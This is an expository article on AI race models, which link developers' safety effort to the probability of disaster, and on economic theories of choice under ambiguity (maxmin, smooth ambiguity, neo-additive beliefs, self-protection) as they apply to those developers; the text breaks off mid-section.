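# Unknown and ambiguous risk functions in AI race models

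## How AI race models link safety effort to the chance of disaster

An AI race model describes mathematically how several developers, either companies or states, compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. The winner gets a large prize, such as profits or military advantage, but the system may also cause a disaster that destroys the prize for everybody. Developers can make a disaster less likely by putting money, staff and computing power into safety, but that leaves less for going faster. Economists and AI governance researchers use these models to work out how much safety developers will choose when nobody forces them to choose more.

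A modeller has to specify how safety effort reduces the chance of disaster. Safety effort, s, is the share of a developer's resources, from 0 to 1, that goes to preventing disaster. The risk function p(s) is the probability of disaster at effort level s, and the survival probability is q(s) = 1 - p(s). A simple example is p(s) = a(1 - ks), where the severity a is the probability of disaster with no safety effort and the effectiveness k measures how strongly effort lowers that probability.

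In most race models, the developers know the function that links safety effort to the chance of disaster. They cannot tell whether a disaster will happen, but they know exactly how much spending another tenth of their budget on safety would change the odds. Real developers know far less, and it is not obvious how their ignorance affects their behavior. A developer that fears the worst might slow down, or it might suspect that safety spending achieves very little and speed up.

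### The parts of a race

The resources left over after safety, x = 1 - s, go to speed. A contest success function turns the competitors' speeds into their chances of winning. The most common one carries the name of the economist Gordon Tullock, and Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, uses it in this form:

chance that developer i wins = x_i^α / (x_1^α + ... + x_N^α)

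The exponent α sets how strongly a developer's speed affects its chance of winning. If one developer puts 0.6 of its resources into speed and its only rival puts in 0.4, the faster one wins 60% of the time when α is 1, 69% when α is 2 and 88% when α is 5. Its chance of winning approaches 100% as α grows without limit, and 50% as α approaches 0. Researchers call races with a high α decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases a developer's chance of winning.

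A developer receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and b if a rival wins safely. This loser's share, b, is usually between 0 and 1.

Modellers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. Such an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Two developers may both prefer that both go slowly, yet each may lose by being the only one to slow down. At the equilibrium, each developer weighs how much a little less safety would improve its chance of winning, given by the slope of the contest success function, against how much it would raise the chance of disaster, given by the slope of the risk function.

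### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016. In its model, each of n teams is randomly assigned a capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is c - s. The team with the highest score always builds the first AI, however small its lead. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 - s. Once the winner is determined, the other teams' safety levels don't affect the probability of disaster.

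The greater a team's enmity e towards the others, the more it wants to avoid losing. A rival's safe win is worth 1 - e to the team, so the loser's share b equals 1 - e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which extends the model, gives the example of e = 0.4, at which a team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. Skimping on safety gains a team little when the ceiling μ is high, because skill mostly decides the race, but it can easily decide the winner when μ is low.

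Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three conditions of information. In the simplest, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s - (1 - e)s = es, so it gains εes/μ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

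s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number exceeds 1.

When each team knows its own capability but not the others', similar reasoning gives s = c/(en - e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams cut corners on safety, which strong teams have less need to do.

When all capabilities are public, only the capability gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader's safety level is s_top, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under s_top - Δ. Its payoff would then be about s_top - Δ, compared with (1 - e)s_top if it loses. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s_top is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

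For two teams and μ = 1.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know about capabilities | Enmity 1 (b = 0) | Enmity 0.5 (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% |
| Their own only | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% |

Ignorance of capabilities is the safest condition in both columns, and the paper is best known for this result. The result does not cover unknown risk functions, although it is easy to misread that way. Even in the top row, every team knows that a safety level of 0.7 means a 70% chance of avoiding disaster. In the notation above, every team knows that severity and effectiveness both equal 1.

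Equating safety with the chance of survival is partly a choice of units, because one can always measure safety by how much it raises that chance. The real assumption is in the score, c - s, which implies that each extra point of survival reduces speed by one point, from the first point to the last. The model also assumes that all the teams know this tradeoff.

One can see what they would need to know by letting s stand for effort and leaving q(s) open. The steps for the no-information case then lead to the condition

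q'(s)/q(s) = en/μ,

where q'(s) is the extra survival that a little more effort buys. The left side is the proportional gain in survival from effort. Teams that do not know it cannot locate the equilibrium. Polborn reaches a similar condition with a different contest and calls the corresponding quantity the survival elasticity. Armstrong and colleagues do mention, in a footnote, that one could add uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes. They leave it out because the simple model already yields useful insights.

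### Other formulas for the same link

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replace the single choice with a race of many rounds. In each round a developer acts either safely, at a cost, or unsafely, at no cost and v times as fast. (They write s for this speed factor.) An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, with probability

p = p_r × (unsafe rounds / all rounds).

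If s is the share of rounds a developer plays safely, the chance of disaster is p(s) = p_r(1 - s). This is a straight line with severity p_r and effectiveness 1, so halving the share of unsafe rounds halves the risk. In the main version of the model, only the developer who took the risk suffers the setback, though the results also hold when others share the damage.

Developers in this model tend to copy whichever strategy has the higher payoff rather than calculate an equilibrium, so knowledge of p_r enters through the payoffs. For races that end soon, Han and colleagues find that everyone does better if all play safe when p_r is above 1 - 1/v, but that safe play spreads by copying only when p_r is above 1 - 1/(3v). With v = 1.5, the two cut-offs are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, regulation does harm because it holds back gains that were worth the risk. Between the cut-offs, regulation helps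 because unsafe play spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off. Above 0.78, developers play safe without regulation.

So the right policy changes twice as p_r rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and p_r is a free parameter. Han and colleagues say it is essential to know what risks to expect. In later models of this kind, researchers still choose the value. For example, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which studies how language models play such a race, fixes the maximum risk at one of three levels for each race.

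A third model comes from economists at Chicago and Vanderbilt. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, let firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Completion times are random, and a faster firm is more likely to finish first. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026), in *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, a seminar version of the work, make the probability of catastrophe depend on the speed-to-safety ratio of whichever firm gets there first. In general form, that is

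p = f(x/s), with f rising in the ratio.

The ratio is 9 for a firm that puts a tenth of its resources into safety, 4 for one that puts in a fifth, and 1 for one that puts in half. A higher ratio means a higher risk, but the size of the risk at each ratio depends entirely on f. If f(z) = z/(1 + z), the formula reduces to p = 1 - s, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's straight line. If f is a tenth of that, the risk at each ratio is a tenth as large.

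Firms in this model need to know f because they compare expected payoffs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms above which every firm races, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. A firm that did not know f could not tell whether the number of firms was above the critical number.

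The models also differ in whose safety effort determines the risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, it is the winner's. Polborn's model uses the least careful developer's effort, because every developer ends up with a working product and any one of them can cause the catastrophe. This affects what the models imply about adding competitors. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams mean more danger when capabilities are either wholly unknown or public, whereas in Polborn's model two competitors are the worst case and adding more reduces recklessness. The models' contests also differ, so the risk function may not explain the whole difference. In all these models, developers can calculate with the risk function. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) explicitly describes its hazard as "a known function" of the firms' technology levels.

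### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urns

"The developers do not know the risk" can mean several things, and the theory of ambiguity covers only one of them. As an example, suppose the chance of disaster is p(s) = a(1 - ks), with a severity of 0.5 and a developer whose safety effort s is 0.4.

Suppose first that the developer knows that k is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 40%. The developer knows the risk function but not whether disaster will happen, just as a roulette player knows the odds but not where the ball will land. Economists call uncertainty with known probabilities "risk", and it is the only uncertainty about disaster in the three models described above.

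Suppose that k is either 0.2 or 0.8 and the developer considers the two equally likely. These probabilities are its prior. The chance of disaster is 46% under one candidate and 34% under the other, so the average is 40%. Only this average matters to a developer who maximises expected payoff, because that payoff rises linearly with the survival probability. The developer will therefore act exactly as if it knew that k was 0.5. Polborn's model works the same way. The technology is safe below a critical level of recklessness, and catastrophe is certain at that level. Everyone knows the probability distribution of the critical level but not its actual value. Averaging over that distribution gives a smooth risk curve, which the developers respond to.

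In a race where everyone moves once, not knowing the risk function changes nothing as long as the developers share a prior and maximise expected payoff. It does matter if they can learn during the race and change course, or if their priors differ, as in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), where one developer may believe safety is harder to achieve than its rivals do.

In the remaining case, the developer cannot assign a probability to k = 0.2. It knows that the chance of disaster is between 34% and 46%, but it cannot calculate an average. This kind of uncertainty, in which the probabilities themselves are unknown, is called ambiguity.

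Many people do not treat ignorance as fifty-fifty odds, though that may seem the natural choice for a developer in this position. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* makes the classic argument for this with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. You win a prize if you draw the colour you named. Many people choose the urn with the known mix whether they are asked to bet on red or on black.

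No single probability can account for both choices. Let r be the probability a person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn when betting on red implies that r is below one half. Preferring it when betting on black implies that 1 - r is below one half, so r is above one half. Someone who thought red and black equally likely would not care which urn they used. People who make both choices are avoiding the unknown odds themselves, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

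Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", many of the same people prefer the second, because it covers exactly 60 balls. Adding yellow to both bets should not have changed how they ranked red and black. This example is closer to the developer's situation, where some odds are known and others are not, and where an action's appeal can depend on whether it cancels out the effect of the unknown odds.

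### Why the function is hard to know for AI

Engineers usually learn a risk function by comparing the number of failures in plants or aircraft with more and less protection. There is no record of AI disasters as large as those in these models, and a disaster bad enough to end the race would make a second observation impossible. Han and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is well developed and widely used.

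A calculated risk can replace a record of past outcomes only if the underlying model is right. Polborn recalls the fear in the Manhattan Project that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly would have stopped work if the calculated chance had been above roughly three in a million, and it came out slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy". Under any one physical model, the atmosphere either ignites or does not, so the real uncertainty is whether the physicists picked the right model. Weapons designers of the period did pick wrong models. One hydrogen bomb test yielded two and a half times the predicted energy because they had assumed that one isotope in the fuel was nearly inert. Polborn suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic figure for ignition. That is more than three thousand times Compton's limit,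 but it rests only on a judgement about how often such models fail.

Recent AI race models with detailed formulas also lack measurements of how effective safety work is. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per month given that none has happened yet. A year of safety research at the baseline level cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan chose this figure so that the model would reproduce a forecasting group's scenario in which a safety regime cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. It has no experimental basis, and Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The choice matters because, if safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down could even increase the danger by keeping risky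 systems in use for longer before the next stage.

Expert estimates of AI risk mostly address how likely a disaster is, and seldom how much a given safety effort would change that likelihood, so they do not settle which risk function a model should use. Suppose developers now spend a fifth of their resources on safety and everyone agrees that the chance of disaster is 18%. That figure fits a severity of 0.225 with an effectiveness of 1, where full safety effort would remove the danger, but it also fits a severity of 0.18 with an effectiveness of 0, where safety effort does nothing.

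## How to model choice when probabilities are unknown

Economists have several formulas for choosing when probabilities are unknown, and the formulas can lead to different actions on the same facts. To compare them, suppose a developer with no rival is about to launch a system. If it launches without safety effort, the probability of disaster is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, so the survival probability is between 0.2 and 0.6. A safe launch is worth 1 and a disaster 0. The developer can also use a safeguard that removes the danger completely but reduces its payoff by 0.65, which leaves it with 0.35 for certain.

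If the developer knew the chance of disaster, it would buy the safeguard whenever that chance was above 65%. The range includes values above and below 65%, so the developer needs a rule for turning a range into a decision.

### Averaging over the models

Economists call each candidate for the true probabilities a model. An expected-utility maximiser gives every model i a weight m_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and values an action at

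m_1V_1 + m_2V_2 + ... + m_nV_n,

where V_i is the action's expected payoff if model i is right. A developer that puts half its weight on 40% and half on 80% values the unguarded launch at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. That is more than 0.35, so it turns the safeguard down. It would have paid at most 0.6.

As in the earlier example with two values of k, only the average probability matters in a one-shot choice, so the launch would also be worth 0.4 if the two models gave probabilities of 20% and 100%. This is because an average of expected values is itself an expected value, calculated with the average model, as *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011), a survey of the field, explains. The same holds for a risk-averse developer, who calculates each V_i with a curved utility function, because the weights still matter only through the average probabilities.

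What such a developer uses is the average risk function, which can differ from the function with average parameters. With p(s) = a(1 - ks), the average is

(average of a) - (average of a × k) × s.

Suppose two cases have equal weight, one with a severity of 0.8 and an effectiveness of 0.2, the other with a severity of 0.4 and an effectiveness of 0.8. Full safety effort then lowers the average risk by 0.24. Multiplying the average severity of 0.6 by the average effectiveness of 0.5 gives 0.30, which overstates the reduction because safety effort is less effective in the more severe case.

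### Maxmin and its relatives

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin model, published in 1989, does without weights. It starts from a set of models and values an action at

the lowest V_i in the set.

The unguarded launch is worth 0.2, its expected payoff if the chance of disaster is 80%. The developer buys the safeguard and would have paid up to 0.8 for it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from assumptions about choices. Standard theory assumes that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which one you prefer. They kept this assumption only for third options whose payoff does not depend on the unknown probabilities. They also assumed that a mix of two equally good options is never worse than either one. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, for instance, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black gives a known 50% chance of winning, which an ambiguity-averse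 person prefers to either bet.

Looking only at the worst model seems extreme, and alpha-maxmin softens it by adding the best one:

w × (lowest V_i) + (1 - w) × (highest V_i).

The weight w measures pessimism. Most authors call it α, which already stands for the contest exponent in race models, and some put it on the best case instead. With w = 0.75 the unguarded launch is worth 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the developer still buys. With w = 0.5 it is worth 0.4, the same as under equal weights. *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) reports a general result by Beissner and Werner that covers this case. When the set of models is symmetric around a central one, w = 0.5 gives expected utility under the central model. Alpha-maxmin has been hard to justify from assumptions about choice. Gilboa and Marinacci point to a proof that, with finitely many possible states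 of the world, one well-known set of axioms for it allows only a weight of 0 or 1.

Neo-additive beliefs, which Alain Chateauneuf, Jürgen Eichberger and Simon Grant introduced in 2007, start from a single probability estimate that the decision maker only partly trusts. If d is the degree of distrust, an action is worth

(1 - d) × (expected payoff under the estimate) + d × [w × (worst outcome) + (1 - w) × (best outcome)].

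The extremes here are outcomes, disaster or a safe launch, whereas alpha-maxmin uses the highest and lowest expected payoffs. Suppose the estimated probability of disaster is 60%, d = 0.5 and w = 0.75. The unguarded launch is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325, and the developer buys. One can also read 0.325 as the weight of the developer's belief in survival. The same calculation gives disaster a weight of 0.425. Economists call such beliefs non-additive because the two weights add up to only 0.75. This model is a case of Choquet expected utility, which *Higher-Order Ambiguity Attitudes* (Aygün, Laeven and Stadje, 2025) sets out. In Choquet expected utility, each step up from a worse payoff to a better one is multiplied by the weight of belief in getting at least the better payoff.

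Distrust also makes the developer less responsive to its own estimate. At d = 0.5, a ten-point increase in the estimated survival probability raises the value of launching by only five points.

### Smooth ambiguity preferences

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, brought the weights back. Their decision maker has a prior over the models, as an expected-utility maximiser does, but passes each V_i through an increasing function φ before averaging:

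m_1φ(V_1) + m_2φ(V_2) + ... + m_nφ(V_n).

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, flattening as V_i rises, a gain under a model with low V_i counts for more than an equal gain under a model with high V_i. The prior represents the decision maker's beliefs about which model is right, and the curvature of φ represents how much the decision maker dislikes not knowing.

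A common choice is φ(x) = -e^(-λx)/λ, where λ measures ambiguity aversion. With equal weights on risks of 40% and 80%, the unguarded launch is as good as a guaranteed payoff of 0.36 when λ is 2, 0.31 when λ is 5, 0.27 when λ is 10 and 0.21 when λ is 50. The developer therefore rejects the safeguard when λ is 2 and adopts it at the three higher values.

The numbers approach 0.2, the maxmin answer. When λ is 50, the term for the 80% model is almost 500 million times as large as the term for the 40% model. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) prove in a working paper that maxmin is the general limit as ambiguity aversion grows without bound. In that limit, the prior weights stop mattering as long as they are above zero, so a model to which the developer gives a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one it thinks almost certain.

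| Formula | Settings | Value of launching unguarded | Buys at 0.65? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Equal weights on 40% and 80% | 0.40 | No |
| Maxmin | Range from 40% to 80% | 0.20 | Yes |
| Alpha-maxmin | Same range, w = 0.75 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Neo-additive | Estimate of 60%, d = 0.5, w = 0.75 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Smooth | Equal weights, λ = 2 | 0.36 | No |
| Smooth | Equal weights, λ = 5 | 0.31 | Yes |

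Because the smooth formula uses every model, it can distinguish between actions that the maxmin family ranks equally. In an example from Klibanoff and colleagues, one action has expected payoffs of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4 under four models, and another has 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. Maxmin and alpha-maxmin rank the two equally because they have the same lowest and highest expected payoffs. A smooth decision maker with a concave φ and equal weights prefers the first, because its expected payoff depends less on which model is true.

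### The tilted prior

A smooth decision maker behaves at the margin like an expected-utility maximiser with more pessimistic beliefs. Suppose the developer can buy any fraction t of the safeguard, and that doing so moves its expected payoff the same fraction of the way towards the certain 0.35. Its expected payoff is then 0.2 + 0.15t under the bad model and 0.6 - 0.25t under the good one.

An expected-utility maximiser compares the gain of 0.15 with the loss of 0.25, each multiplied by the weight of its model. The smooth developer does the same, except that differentiating φ(V_i) multiplies each term by the slope φ'(V_i). It therefore acts as if the weight of model i were

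m_iφ'(V_i) / [m_1φ'(V_1) + ... + m_nφ'(V_n)].

A concave function is steepest where the payoff is low, so models with low payoffs gain weight. Gollier (2009) derives this for an investor in *Portfolio choices and asset prices* and credits the observation to a 2005 paper by Taboga.

With λ = 5 and no safeguard, the equal weights become 88% on the bad model and 12% on the good one. Buying some of the safeguard is clearly worthwhile at those weights, but each purchase brings the payoffs under the two models closer together, which moves the weights back towards equal. The developer stops at about three quarters of the safeguard, where the weights are 62.5% and 37.5%. An expected-utility maximiser with these final weights would value the unguarded launch at exactly 0.35, so it too would have no reason to buy more or less.

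The pessimistic tilt in the developer's beliefs thus depends on the action, so no single pessimistic prior can represent the developer in every choice. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) restates the result as a problem in which an investor picks the best strategy against an unfavourably distorted belief.

Putting extra weight on the bad models does not always lead to a smaller bet. Gollier constructs an investor who is unsure which of two distributions describes an asset's returns. The investor buys 1 unit without ambiguity aversion and about 1.2 units with strong ambiguity aversion. The worse distribution is also riskier, but an investor certain of it would hold 1.33 units.

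### Where the set of models comes from

The calculations above took the range from 40% to 80% as given, but in practice somebody has to decide which models belong in the set. The set can come from disagreement between experts. Gilboa and Marinacci entered the same details for a 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart-disease risk and got 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53%. The results differ this much even though the calculators are based on data from large numbers of past patients. The set can also come from statistical estimation, in which case it might contain every value inside a 95% confidence interval. A third method takes one reference model and adds all the models within a certain distance of it, but somebody must choose that distance.

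Under maxmin, this choice can determine whether the developer buys the safeguard. If the range is centred on 60% and extends h percentage points either way, the worst survival probability is (40 − h)%, so the developer buys the safeguard at a price of 0.65 exactly when h is more than 5. The developer declines if a panel's estimates run from 56% to 64%, but buys if one more expert says 66%. Adding an expert who says 30% has no effect, because maxmin ignores the favourable end of the range. If every probability from 0% to 100% is admissible, the unguarded launch is worth nothing and the developer will pay any price below 1.

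Adding models to the set can also count against the safeguard. *Playing it Safe* (2023) points out that the safe action may do especially badly in the new models. Suppose the developer adds a model in which the safeguard lowers the chance of disaster only from 60% to 50%. The guarded launch is then worth 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 in its worst case, while the unguarded launch is still worth 0.2. Adding this one model therefore makes the maxmin developer refuse the safeguard.

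The theory does not guarantee that the set of probabilities describes what the developer knows. Gilboa and Marinacci give the example of someone who bets on a coin as if heads had a probability of one half. That person may know the coin is fair, or may know nothing about it and not mind the ignorance. Likewise, a developer that acts on a range of 55% to 65% may have good evidence, or may have poor evidence and a high tolerance for ignorance. Klibanoff and colleagues object to maxmin for this reason. When an economist widens the set to see what "more ambiguity" does, the result may reflect worse information, a more cautious attitude or both.

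The smooth model separates ambiguity from the decision maker's attitude toward it, but it requires a prior over the possible probability models. That is a demanding requirement for a developer that cannot put a probability on disaster. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the smooth model a newer foundation and study a special case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true model, though a disaster that can happen only once provides no such data.

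### Is it rational to avoid unknown odds?

Experiments have not identified a single formula that describes how people choose. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets. One asset paid out with a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that summed to two thirds. A version of alpha-maxmin fitted better for 43% of the subjects, and a single set of probabilities fitted better for 45%. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was usually just above one half, which suggests mild ambiguity aversion. The stakes were ordinary laboratory payments, so the results are a weak guide to how a company would treat a possible catastrophe.

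Theorists disagree about whether people should choose this way. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain plausible axioms acts as if they assign probabilities to events and maximise expected utility. Gilboa and Marinacci reply that the axioms require people to have probabilities but don't determine which ones. A person with no evidence must then pick numbers arbitrarily and base important decisions on them, and Gilboa and Marinacci think it more rational to admit ignorance.

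Defenders of expected utility argue that one half is the natural probability for each color in Ellsberg's unknown urn because the information about red and black is symmetric. They add that choosing the color by coin toss makes the bet fair anyway. Gilboa and Marinacci find this reasoning tempting for urns but deny that it carries over to most real decisions. Global temperature will either rise by at least four degrees or not, but this doesn't make the probability of such a rise one half. The same reasoning would also give one half for a rise of at least five degrees. Like the temperature, the effectiveness of AI safety work seems to lack the urn's symmetry.

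*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, a 2009 article by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, is the best-known attack on ambiguity aversion as a standard of rationality. They argue that people who make Ellsberg's choices can end up refusing free information or letting irrelevant sunk costs sway them. They also object that theories of ambiguity aversion lack a satisfactory account of how beliefs change with evidence. They attribute Ellsberg's choices to a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, people learn to avoid bets with unknown odds because whoever offers the bet may have rigged it, and they keep avoiding such bets in laboratory experiments that aren't rigged.

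Marciano Siniscalchi answered that refusing information can be sensible. Information is still useful to ambiguity-averse people, but they may foresee that it will lead them to make a later choice that they now consider wrong. Staying uninformed helps them stick to their original plan. Sujoy Mukerji, one of the creators of the smooth model, also replied, defending the use of ambiguity-averse preferences in economics.

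These objections about information and sunk costs concern decisions made over time, so they matter little for a developer that chooses its safety effort once. The point about rigged bets does apply, because no opponent chooses the risk function to hurt the developer. A rule that always assumes the worst model therefore needs some other justification, such as the size of the loss.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein looks for that justification in a related rule called maximin, under which the chooser ignores probabilities and takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the safeguard example, this means paying any price below 1, even if the chance of disaster is known to be tiny, because a disaster remains possible without the safeguard. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule suitable when three conditions all hold: reliable probabilities are missing, the chooser cares little about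 gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions.

Sunstein accepts that AI may meet the first condition, and doubts that anyone has a basis for putting the probability of horrific harm within fifty years at, say, 10% or 60%. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary benefits for health, safety and incomes. A society that paid to remove every conceivable catastrophe could also run out of money to deal with less terrible but far more likely dangers.

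Economists often object that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection depends on knowing the probabilities, though it has more force when the chance of catastrophe is known to lie in a low range. He would weigh how much worse the worst case is against the cost of the precaution, and he finds strong protective measures reasonable when catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. His approach relies on a judgement about the stakes and gives no formula for how much safety effort to choose.

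### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Every formula in this section requires a list of possible outcomes. The models in the set assign different probabilities to these outcomes, but they all use the same list. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that for advanced AI the list is incomplete. They divide catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has thought of. Ordinary probability theory cannot be applied to the last group because it requires events that one can describe and tell apart. A new medicine is easier to assess because doctors may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and where to look for it.

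Grouping all bad outcomes under "disaster" can hide this problem in a race model. A developer might defend a probability range of 40% to 80% for that category, but would find it much harder to say how much a particular safeguard lowers the probability, because that depends on which disasters the category includes. For example, a safeguard against the theft of model weights may do nothing about a danger that nobody has described.

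Carpenter and colleagues propose deliberately adding to the list of imagined catastrophes. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. An agency then combines the estimates, publishes them and commissions the next story. Each round adds an event for which developers can at least argue about a range of probabilities, though Carpenter and colleagues do not expect the process to uncover every unimagined event. The United States already does something similar for terrorism. Its insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

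## Does ambiguity make a single decision maker more careful?

In the earlier example, ambiguity aversion made the developer willing to pay more for a safeguard that removed the danger completely. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) prove in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* that this holds in general under smooth ambiguity preferences. Eliminating a risk also eliminates the uncertainty about its probability, and an ambiguity-averse person will pay extra for that.

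Most safety work lowers the chance of disaster without eliminating it. In that case, ambiguity aversion can raise or lower safety effort, even for a decision maker with no rival. Economists have worked out when it raises effort and when it lowers it for risks such as burglary, fire and heart disease, and much of what they found applies to AI developers.

### Preventing a loss and shrinking it

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished two ways of dealing with a possible loss: self-protection, which lowers its probability, and self-insurance, which makes it smaller if it happens. *Prevention and precaution*, a survey by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives stronger locks as an example of self-protection and sprinklers as an example of self-insurance. Good brakes do both, because they prevent some crashes and make others less severe. For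 an AI developer, testing a system before release is self-protection, while an emergency plan that limits the damage is self-insurance. In the race models described earlier, disaster is worth 0 however well the developer has prepared for it, so all safety effort in those models is self-protection.

Ambiguity aversion can make a person willing to pay more for self-insurance. Suppose a person has 100 and may lose 64 of it. Their utility is the square root of their wealth, so it is 10 without the loss and 6 with it. The chance of loss is either 30% or 70%, and the person gives each possibility a weight of one half. A sprinkler system would leave them with 49 instead of 36 after a loss, before subtracting its price. An expected-utility maximiser would pay up to 7.96 for it, and someone with maxmin preferences, who considers only the 70% case, would pay up to 10.24. An ambiguity-averse person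 pays more because they focus on the case where a loss is likely, which is when sprinklers are most useful. Alary and colleagues credit Snow's *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection* (2011) with proving that ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance whenever the only possible outcomes are a loss and no loss.

Self-protection is harder to predict, even when the odds are known. Locks make a burglary less likely, but the owner pays for them whether or not a burglar gets in, so someone who buys locks and is still burgled ends up poorer than someone who is burgled without them. Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that more risk-averse people do not always spend more on self-protection. With a quadratic utility function, greater risk aversion raises spending if the initial chance of loss is below one half and lowers it if the chance is above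 one half.

### The general condition

Let W be the decision maker's wealth, L the possible loss and s the effort, which in this part is an amount of money. If model i gives a chance of loss p_i(s), the expected payoff under that model is

V_i(s) = p_i(s)u(W - L - s) + (1 - p_i(s))u(W - s).

Spending a little more changes this payoff by the net benefit N_i, which is

N_i = -p_i'(s)D - [p_i(s)u'(W - L - s) + (1 - p_i(s))u'(W - s)].

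Here D is the utility lost in an accident, u(W - s) - u(W - L - s). The first term is the benefit of effort, a lower chance of losing D. The term in brackets is the cost, the expected value of the money spent. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the effort at which the net benefits, weighted by the prior, sum to zero:

m_1N_1 + m_2N_2 + ... + m_nN_n = 0.

With smooth ambiguity preferences, the condition becomes

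m_1φ'(V_1)N_1 + m_2φ'(V_2)N_2 + ... + m_nφ'(V_n)N_n = 0.

As described earlier, the slope φ'(V_i) gives extra weight to models with low payoffs. Suppose an ambiguity-averse person starts from the expected-utility choice, where the net benefits average to zero. If the net benefit is higher in the bad models, the extra weight makes the average positive and the person spends more. If it is lower, the person spends less. Alary and colleagues prove this rule for any problem in which the payoff has a single peak in effort. They also prove that the condition is necessary. If the net benefit does not consistently rise or fall as the models get worse, whether ambiguity aversion raises effort depends on the weights in the prior.

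The answer therefore depends on how much effort helps in the bad models and how much the decision maker gives up for it there, as well as on pessimism.

### Two precautions with the same average effect

Snow assumed that effort reduces the chance of loss by the same proportion in every model. In the terms used for AI developers, the severity a_i is unknown but the effect of effort is not:

p_i(s) = a_i × g(s), with g falling as s rises.

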